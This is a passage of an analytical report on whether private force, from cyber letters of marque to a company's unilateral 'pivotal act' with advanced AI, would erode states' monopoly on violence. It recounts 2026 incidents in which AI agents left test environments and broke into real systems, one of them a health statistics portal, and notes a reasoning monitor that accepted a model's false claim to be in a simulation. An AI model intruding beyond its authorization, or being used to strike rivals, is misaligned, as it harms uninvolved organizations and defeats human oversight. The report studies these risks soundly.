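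Government control is also supposed to make the program legal. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, exempts authorized law enforcement activity. Cooper and Chertoff write that no court has decided whether this exemption protects a company working for an agency. They add that contractors cannot claim the government's immunity for conduct it did not order or authorize, which could include the actions of an AI agent that exceeded its limits.

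The definition of a target creates a further difficulty because it could include a group that works for a foreign state only some of the time. It excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction, but officials are to assume a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* (2026) gives the example of Maksim Yakubets, the alleged leader of the Evil Corp cybercrime group. According to the U.S. Treasury, he worked for Russia's Federal Security Service while his organization stole for profit.

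Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told Defense One that this could "call the Russians' bluff". Russia would have to either admit its relationship with the hackers or let them take the damage. The Americans relied on the same logic when they attacked in Syria in 2018. That logic works only if the hackers really are deniable, and Daniel warned of much greater consequences if a company hit Russian intelligence officers by mistake.

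Criminals also work through other people's hijacked computers, so a company following an approved plan could wipe a server that turns out to belong to a foreign hospital. The bond would not help the hospital, since it secures the company's contract with the U.S. government, and the memorandum gives nobody a right to sue. The Department of Homeland Security did not reply when Defense One asked who would bear responsibility for a misidentified target. The memorandum's wording suggests that the United States would, because every operation is to be "exclusively conducted on behalf of" the federal government, which makes it hard to treat a mistake as the contractor's private affair.

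It is uncertain how many companies will take part. Bailey, in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that executives of companies large enough to matter will accept such poorly defined legal and operational risks. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* warns that firms could be asked to act against Mexican drug cartels, which the administration also counts as transnational criminal organizations. The operating procedures were due by October 11. On October 15, DiMolfetta's *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (2026) reported that the administration was finding people to lead the program and had not decided how to pay or protect the companies.

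Congress has considered a separate military version. American contractors already supply tools for hacking foreign adversaries, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Contractors at the Keyboard?* (2026) explains that only uniformed personnel may do the hacking itself. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a trial in which contractors directed by U.S. Cyber Command would use their own equipment to gain access to foreign systems but would not be allowed to damage anything.

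Experts disagreed about how provocative that would be. In Breaking Defense's *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* (2026), Kurt Sanger, a former lawyer for the command, compared it to unlocking a door without permission. Herbert Lin of Stanford compared it to North Koreans digging a tunnel under the border without sending troops through. Gary Brown, another former lawyer for the command, thought contractors who used their own equipment could become legitimate military targets. Unlike the Senate proposal, the August memorandum lets companies cause damage, though only to criminals and under law enforcement authority.

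### The bill for cyber letters of marque

On July 15, four weeks before the memorandum, Senator Mike Lee and Representative Tim Burchett had introduced a bill that would actually bring back privateers. The U.S. Senate's *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act* would use Congress's constitutional power to authorize letters of marque and reprisal, and one of its stated purposes is to pay for private action "modeled upon historic privateering on the high seas".

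| | August memorandum | Lee and Burchett bill |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Presidential order | Proposal before Congress |
| Targets | Foreign criminal groups that no government wholly runs | Foreign people, groups or entities that the President identifies as behind cyberattacks and that appear on a public list |
| Who chooses the operation | The company proposes it, and officials approve it in writing | The holder of the letter, within whatever conditions the President sets |
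| Bond | At least $1 million, if the department requires one | Always required, in an amount the President sets |
| Reward | Not stated | Seized assets and bounties |
| Lawsuits | No immunity stated | None allowed over acts that the letter expressly authorizes |

A president could write narrow letters and supervise their holders closely, but the bill requires neither. The bill authorizes "all means reasonably necessary" to disrupt a target's operations and seize its property abroad. The targets could include governments, since the bill does not exclude them. If Congress ever authorized traditional letters of marque, holders of cyber letters could also operate on land, at sea, in the air or in space, as far as the President allowed. Lee had already introduced a bill in December 2025 to let private citizens fight drug cartels on land and sea.

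*Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026), from Senator Mike Lee's office, quotes him describing the plan as "stealing from America's enemies" and "splitting the profits with the federal government". The bill's text is less clear about the split. The President may claim up to 15 percent of what a letter holder recovers, to pay for bounties, and an informant without a letter may receive up to 5 percent. Another clause sends recovered funds not spent on these rewards to a fund for crime victims. Read literally, that could include the holder's share, although the sponsors presumably did not intend this.

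The bill also has no equivalent of the prize court. Holders must log what they seize and keep the log for at least five years, but no judge has to decide whether the property belonged to the target. An innocent owner of seized cryptocurrency would have no set procedure for claiming it, and the immunity clause would block a suit against the holder over anything the letter expressly authorized. Americans whose money the criminals had stolen would have the same difficulty, although the return of stolen funds is one of the bill's aims. Foreign courts would not have to respect the holder's immunity.

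If Congress passed the bill, the United States would again license private people to attack foreigners for profit. This would break the wider settlement, though not the Declaration of Paris, which covers ships and which the United States never joined. Hardy wrote in September that the bill was not advancing.

Prize courts, another old institution, might return without privateers. In August 2026, *U.S. Mulls Reviving Wartime 'Prize Courts' to Seize Iranian Tankers* (Uniyal, 2026) relayed media reports that the Trump administration was preparing to revive the courts, dormant since the Second World War, to quickly confiscate and sell captured Iranian oil. Prize courts always judged captures by navies as well as by privateers. Under the reported plan, the proceeds would go to the treasury and no private captor would choose the ships or profit from them, so the state would keep its monopoly on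 external violence. Brett and Evans (2026), in *Prize Courts Are Still Good Law*, accept that the courts remain lawful but argue that the proposal misunderstands modern naval warfare.

### Whether the monopoly is eroding

One can read these cases as a slow return of private force. Governments hired companies to train armies in the 1990s and guard diplomats in the 2000s. Russia used one to fight a large part of a war, and the United States now plans to let private parties attack foreign computers. On this reading, a government's dependence on a company matters more than the formal chain of command. A government that cannot protect its capital or reach its targets without a company will find it hard to refuse what the company wants. Brown feared that the Senate proposal would "nibble away" at the norms that protect civilian infrastructure. Foreign governments could also copy the American program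 with looser rules.

Another interpretation is that states still decide when private force may be used. Executive Outcomes left when its employer signed a peace agreement, and Wagner lost its independence within weeks of rebelling against the Russian government. The August memorandum requires an official's signature before a company accesses a foreign computer. Private people own more of the means of force than they did in 1914, but the settlement never prohibited such ownership. The coups of Denard and Hoare were clearer violations than anything the large companies did, because no government had openly authorized the coups.

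The second reading is right about who decides, with Wagner in its last months as the main exception, but it is too optimistic about who is held responsible. Russia avoided responsibility for Wagner for years, with few consequences beyond sanctions. The guards from Nisour Square received pardons, and nobody has said who would compensate the owner of a wrongly destroyed server. If private force stays suppressed because of pressure from other governments, each of these lapses weakens the settlement. The August memorandum exists partly because Russia has long tolerated criminals who attack Americans. Medieval kings issued letters of reprisal for a similar reason, when a foreign ruler would not make his subjects pay for what they had taken.

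## Whether a private AI strike would reverse the settlement

A private AI strike here means a company's use of AI, on its own decision, to disable computers, weapons or AI projects in other countries. The August 2026 memorandum lets American companies damage foreign criminals' computers only after federal officials approve the operation in writing, and a private AI strike would have no such approval. The strike would count as external violence if it did harm comparable to that of armed force, such as destroying another country's data centers or shutting down its air defenses, but not if it only copied files from a foreign server.

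No company has openly planned a private AI strike. The idea comes from a debate about how people could survive advanced AI. The two main participants, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Andrew Critch, did not compare such a strike with privateers or company armies. This report's comparison, including the four outcomes described below, is an inference from the history.

### The argument for a pivotal act

Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless its makers solve problems they are not on course to solve. His subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argued that the first groups to build it would have to carry out a *pivotal act*, one decisive action that ends the danger from everyone else's AI. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

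1. The chips that run AI are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better methods. Two years after the leading developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to.
2. If all the powerful developers hold back, they only delay this, unless progress in both chips and software stops across the whole world.
3. A developer that builds a weak, safe system does not prevent a rival from building a strong one.
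4. So while only one or a few groups have AGI, they must use it to stop others from building a dangerous version.
5. Nothing weak enough to be automatically safe could do this, so the AI that carries out the act must itself be powerful enough to be deadly if its makers have got it wrong.

His stock example was to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processors that train and run AI. He wrote that he did not advocate this and used it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be. He expected every known pivotal act to remain politically unacceptable.

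A pivotal act does not have to be a strike. One commenter on Critch's second essay suggested using AGI to run many fast copies of the best human thinkers, who could watch AI projects around the world and intervene locally. A company might also carry out a strike that disables one foreign competitor and leaves the rest, which would not be pivotal. According to a comment on *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*, the usual meaning of "pivotal act" covers only good "gameboard-flipping" actions. Governments could not use that definition, because they would have to respond to a strike before anyone knew whether it had prevented a catastrophe.

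The case for a strike depends on human extinction being likely without one and on states acting too slowly to prevent it. Grotius similarly defended the capture of the *Santa Catarina* by arguing that people may enforce their own rights where no judge can help. But he could point to injuries the Portuguese had already inflicted, whereas a company that struck to prevent extinction would be acting on a forecast. It would have to judge the forecast as well as its own case.

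Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AGI that completed a pivotal task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. That is a good trade if the alternative is near-certain extinction, but most of the dead would be from countries that had no part in the decision, and their governments might not agree that extinction was otherwise near-certain.

### Critch's objection and the replies

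Two months before *AGI Ruin* appeared, the AI safety researcher Critch (2022) criticized the idea in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. He wrote that dozens of people had told him the first lab with a safe AGI should shut down all other AGI projects by force, and that at least a dozen of them were not joking. By force he meant methods such as hacking rivals' computers, destroying their hardware or threatening them.

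He expected a plan like this to do harm long before anyone carried it out. A lab that meant to attack its neighbors would find it hard to cooperate with them, and as it grew, its staff would distrust each other. Employees who left would tell people at other labs, who would fear for their own safety, race harder and take more risks. Once a team had the means to strike, it would feel pressure to act quickly, before its competitors could defend themselves or shut it down.

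Critch agreed that AGI could cause extinction and that an unsafe project would probably appear if the world allowed it, but he denied that the lab had to strike. It could instead show its AI's abilities to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and those people could help regulate the technology. He even wanted humanity to develop ways of disabling AI hardware in an emergency, including against "an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely". He objected only to AGI companies planning this. The settlement similarly allows force across borders but reserves the decision to states.

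In a second essay that June, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed that many states and companies each contribute a part of the solution. His example was a much more secure internet, with a network of devices that could use an electromagnetic pulse to shut down hardware running rogue AI. He also warned chief executives that people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders might one day take a copy of the AI and use it against their own employer.

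Yudkowsky replied in the comments, asking who would run these devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He wrote that a plan could sound less frightening just because it was vague. He had a point, since disabling a data center in an unwilling country means using force across a border, even if fifty governments agree to it. But when governments make the decision, the target knows whom to negotiate with and whom to hold responsible.

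Other readers asked whether governments would listen at all. One wrote that people who favor pivotal acts mostly do so because they cannot see how to make the United Nations care, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another was mildly skeptical that giving up pivotal acts would make labs less likely to cause a disaster, and much more skeptical that it would make a disaster from any source less likely. A third, who preferred gradual measures, estimated a chance of about 2 to 5 percent that a planned pivotal act would turn out to be the solution.

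Events in 2026 partly support Critch's expectation that labs could turn to outsiders. In July more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the U.S. government to help build a plan for slowing AI down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Clark's newsletter reprinted a statement, signed by the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence among others, which said that the world may need the option to "buy time" and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September OpenAI had paused some of its own development. At least in public, the leading companies were asking governments to restrain everyone, including themselves.

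They had not yet got what they asked for. In late September President Trump was still resisting calls for greater oversight, though he had announced plans for an AI czar and a task force. An American law also would not bind developers in other countries, on whom Yudkowsky's argument depends. His claim that states are too slow looks weaker than it did in 2022, but nobody has refuted it.

### Four ways a government could respond

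One objection to using history here is that AGI would be unlike anything before it. *Pivotal acts means something specific* makes this argument against people who doubt pivotal acts because none has ever happened. The argument is a fair reply to a prediction that such an act would fail. But the earlier cases are better evidence about the aftermath than about whether the act would succeed, because a government would still have to decide whether to punish the company, compensate the victims or take advantage of the result.

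A strike would break the rule against private force but would not by itself repeal it. The Neutrality Act of 1794 remained in force even though filibusters sailed from American ports for decades afterward. The effect on the settlement would depend mostly on how the company's home government responded.

| The home government | Closest earlier case | States do not license private war | States answer for force from their territory | States act against violators |
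|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishes the company and compensates the victims | Britain's payment for the *Alabama*'s raids, though Britain did not punish the builders | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Disowns the strike and keeps the benefit | Russia and the Wagner Group before 2022 | Holds on paper | Fails | Fails |
| Licenses the company in advance | Letters of marque | Fails | Depends on the license | Applies only to companies that exceed their license |
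| Cannot discipline the company | None on this scale | No longer matters | Fails | Fails |

If the government punished the company, the rule would survive. But prosecutors might have trouble with juries. Jurors acquitted William Walker because they admired him, and jurors who believed that a strike had saved them from extinction would have a much better reason to acquit. The government would also have to decide what to do with the company's AI and the lead it had gained. If it fined the executives but let the company keep both, other countries could reasonably suspect that the government was pleased with the result.

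A government might also disown a strike deliberately. If a company destroyed a rival power's AI projects, its home government would gain a military and economic advantage without having ordered an attack. It could follow the old practice of plausible deniability by expressing regret and bringing minor charges, much as South Africa charged Mike Hoare's men with hijacking an airliner but not with the coup its officials had helped to prepare. The ban on licensing private war would stand, but victims could expect no redress, and other governments would have reason to let their own companies strike. A single case might do limited damage, but if several governments copied it, they would restore the situation of about 1600.

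Licensing would be a more open reversal if the license named an enemy and left the company to decide what to attack and when, because it would then be a letter of marque. The cyber bill that Senator Lee and Representative Burchett introduced in July 2026 would permit licenses of this kind, though it was not written for AI companies stopping rival AI projects. If officials instead chose the target and ordered the attack, the company would be a contractor carrying out an act of state, perhaps an act of war, and the settlement allows that.

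A licensed AI company would have an unusual conflict of interest, because it would gain from destroying its competitors' systems even if the government paid it nothing. The Dutch East India Company gained in the same way from uprooting other people's clove trees. A privateer made money from what it captured, so its owners preferred to take an enemy ship intact. A prize court could also give a ship back to its owner, whereas a court could award money for a lost lead in AI research but could not restore it.

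The last possibility is that no state could discipline the company. An AI that could disable foreign weapons could probably disable the home government's too. None of the company-states had this kind of independence. The English East India Company had a huge army, but it needed a government loan, and Parliament used the loan to start taking away its powers. The Grand Catalan Company did destroy its employer in 1311, but it took over only one small state.

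If an AI company became so strong that the government had no leverage over it, no one could uphold the settlement. This would also contradict Thomson's claim that state control over private violence could only expand.

### How a strike would differ from earlier private force

A privateer carried a commission, so foreigners knew which government to complain to, and a court could order the ship's owners to pay damages. A company that struck without permission would operate without a commission or a court to award damages, which makes it more like a filibuster. Filibusters also mixed private interests with causes that many of their countrymen admired. But Walker invaded Mexico with a few dozen men, enough to threaten only a weak state, whereas AI could let a company of a few thousand people threaten a strong one.

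Distance also protected earlier governments from the consequences of private wars. The English and French companies fought each other in India from 1749 to 1754 while their countries were at peace, and neither government treated this as a reason to fight in Europe. A strike on a nuclear power would be harder to contain. If part of its command system suddenly failed, its leaders might assume that another government had caused it and that missiles would follow. They might retaliate before anyone could explain that a company had acted alone.

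This danger gives a home government a stronger reason to prevent private attacks than James I had. It also makes plausible deniability riskier. Russia's denial worked in Syria in 2018 because the United States was willing to accept it. A country that had just lost control of some of its weapons would be much less willing to accept one.

Motive is another difference. Closing neutral ports to prizes largely ended Confederate privateering but did not stop the *Alabama*, which did not need to make money. Like the *Alabama*, a company that believed it was preventing extinction would not be acting for profit. Fines, lost contracts and even prison sentences would seem minor to people who expected to die otherwise. And since a pivotal act has to succeed only once, punishing the company afterwards might be too late. Governments eventually stopped filibusters despite years of weak enforcement, but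 they would have to discover a planned AI strike and block it before it happened.

### AI models that entered real systems in 2026

In 2026, several AI companies found that their models had accidentally broken into other organizations' computers. OpenAI disclosed in July that one of its systems had left a test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed similar cases.

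In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explains that it had given its Claude models hacking exercises and told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic first reported three incidents after checking 141,006 test runs, and later found a fourth. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, but that they never pursued a goal beyond the exercise, worked with other AI agents or tried to hide what they had done.

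These were not private AI strikes, because nobody at the companies decided to attack anyone. But they show that a company's AI can enter real systems without an order from any person, and how governments respond when that happens.

The clearest test of a government's response came from Australia, where the victim was the government itself. On June 19 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. The data was not sensitive, and the government said the agent had not reached any personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) shows from documents tabled in parliament that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12. The company did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until September 10. The email went to an address for tips from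 the public, and nobody read it until the next day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

Albanese made the breach public while he was in New York for the UN General Assembly. He complained by phone to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" to tell Australia, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). He also raised the breach in his UN speech (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). He said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

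OpenAI apologized on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and agreed to send its chief strategy officer before a parliamentary committee. The government ordered a review, and the resulting report, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, covers reporting duties and criminal offenses. By November the government was planning a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It wants to pass an AI safety law in 2027.

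Australia's response resembles the way rulers used to deal with company-states. Albanese took his complaint to the head of OpenAI, and the company responded with an apology and promises. Frederick the Great, by contrast, pressed the British government when he wanted compensation for seized ships. Going to the company made practical sense, since OpenAI had the information and the United States had not ordered anything. But if governments get used to settling such incidents directly with companies, the home state will face less pressure to take responsibility for them.

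### What the American response suggests about a deliberate strike

The American response was cautious. By late September the FBI had not announced any investigation of the AI hacks. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should go after people who created models to commit crimes. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, said the Justice Department would investigate anyone in AI who violated criminal law, and Senator Josh Hawley opened a congressional inquiry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposed the exemption from liability that he said AI companies were asking for.

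The main legal difficulty was intent, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who knowingly or intentionally enter a computer without permission. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said he would not bring a charge under the present law. The law professor Paul Ohm told the Senate that reports about the Hugging Face case would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

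The law already covers the clearest case, a deliberate strike, because executives who ordered one would know that they had no permission. The harder case would be a strike that the company presented as an accident. A company might give an AI a broad goal, remove its safeguards and connect it to the internet, while leaving no record of an order to attack. Executives might then be able to disown the AI, as a king could once disown a captain, and prosecutors would have to prove what the executives had intended.

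Evidence about what the AI did would also come mostly from the company. Anthropic's tests found that monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the company's most serious incident, because the monitor accepted the model's claims to be in a simulation. Anthropic has let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate the incidents with access to transcripts and staff. Such access would be the best protection against a false claim of accident, but so far it depends on the company's consent.

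Repeated accidents should weaken this defense. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could say it had not known that its models might do this. The 1907 convention on neutral powers similarly required governments to stop ships that they had reason to believe would attack a friendly country. In October, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) reported a further disclosure. After the disclosures of 2026, both the companies and the American government have reason to expect more intrusions. If an AI did serious damage abroad, it would be hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

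### The export-control order of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Users regained access on July 1 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) describes the order as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Later that month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small set of American companies at the government's request.

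The legal basis was weak. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and said it used export law for a purpose the law was not designed to serve. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, one difficulty was that although the government could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled exports, the category that would have covered their *weights*, the numbers that make a model work, was part of a rule that the Trump administration had itself rescinded in 2025.

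Anthropic withdrew the models anyway, giving up its best products because one department told it to, on doubtful authority. Companies with armies had sometimes done better against their governments. In 1761 the English East India Company got its way over Pondichéry by threatening to stop supplying the king's troops. That a leading AI company complied is strong evidence that no AI company had escaped state control by the middle of 2026.

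Some observers saw the start of a permanent system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement involuntary licensing, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the government's framework for reviewing new models was voluntary in name only. Axios's *Trump's shadow AI policy* described the government intervening at one company after another without clear rules. A license to release a model is very different from a license to attack foreigners, but by reviewing models before release, the government learns what they can do, and it has shown that it can withdraw them. If one of those models later attacked another country, the government could not easily claim that it had neither the knowledge nor the means to prevent the attack.

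However, the order controlled only who could use models that Anthropic had already released. A company planning a strike would probably use an internal model, and the OpenAI agent that entered the Australian portal was an internal one without the usual safeguards. To prevent a strike, officials would need to know what companies run inside their own data centers.

States have stronger means of controlling AI companies than the rules on releasing models. These companies need chips made in other firms' factories, a lot of electricity, and buildings on some state's territory. The East India Company could collect taxes and pay soldiers in Bengal, months of travel away from Parliament. An AI company's main data centers, by contrast, are where police can enter and officials can cut off the power, and courts can reach its staff and bank accounts.

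These controls work best before a strike. A company that had just destroyed its rivals' chips would own a much larger share of those that remained, and it might keep copies of its AI in several countries. Governments might also have come to depend on its AI for their defense, as Sierra Leone depended on Executive Outcomes. They could still cut off the company's electricity, but they would have to be sure that it could not cut off theirs.
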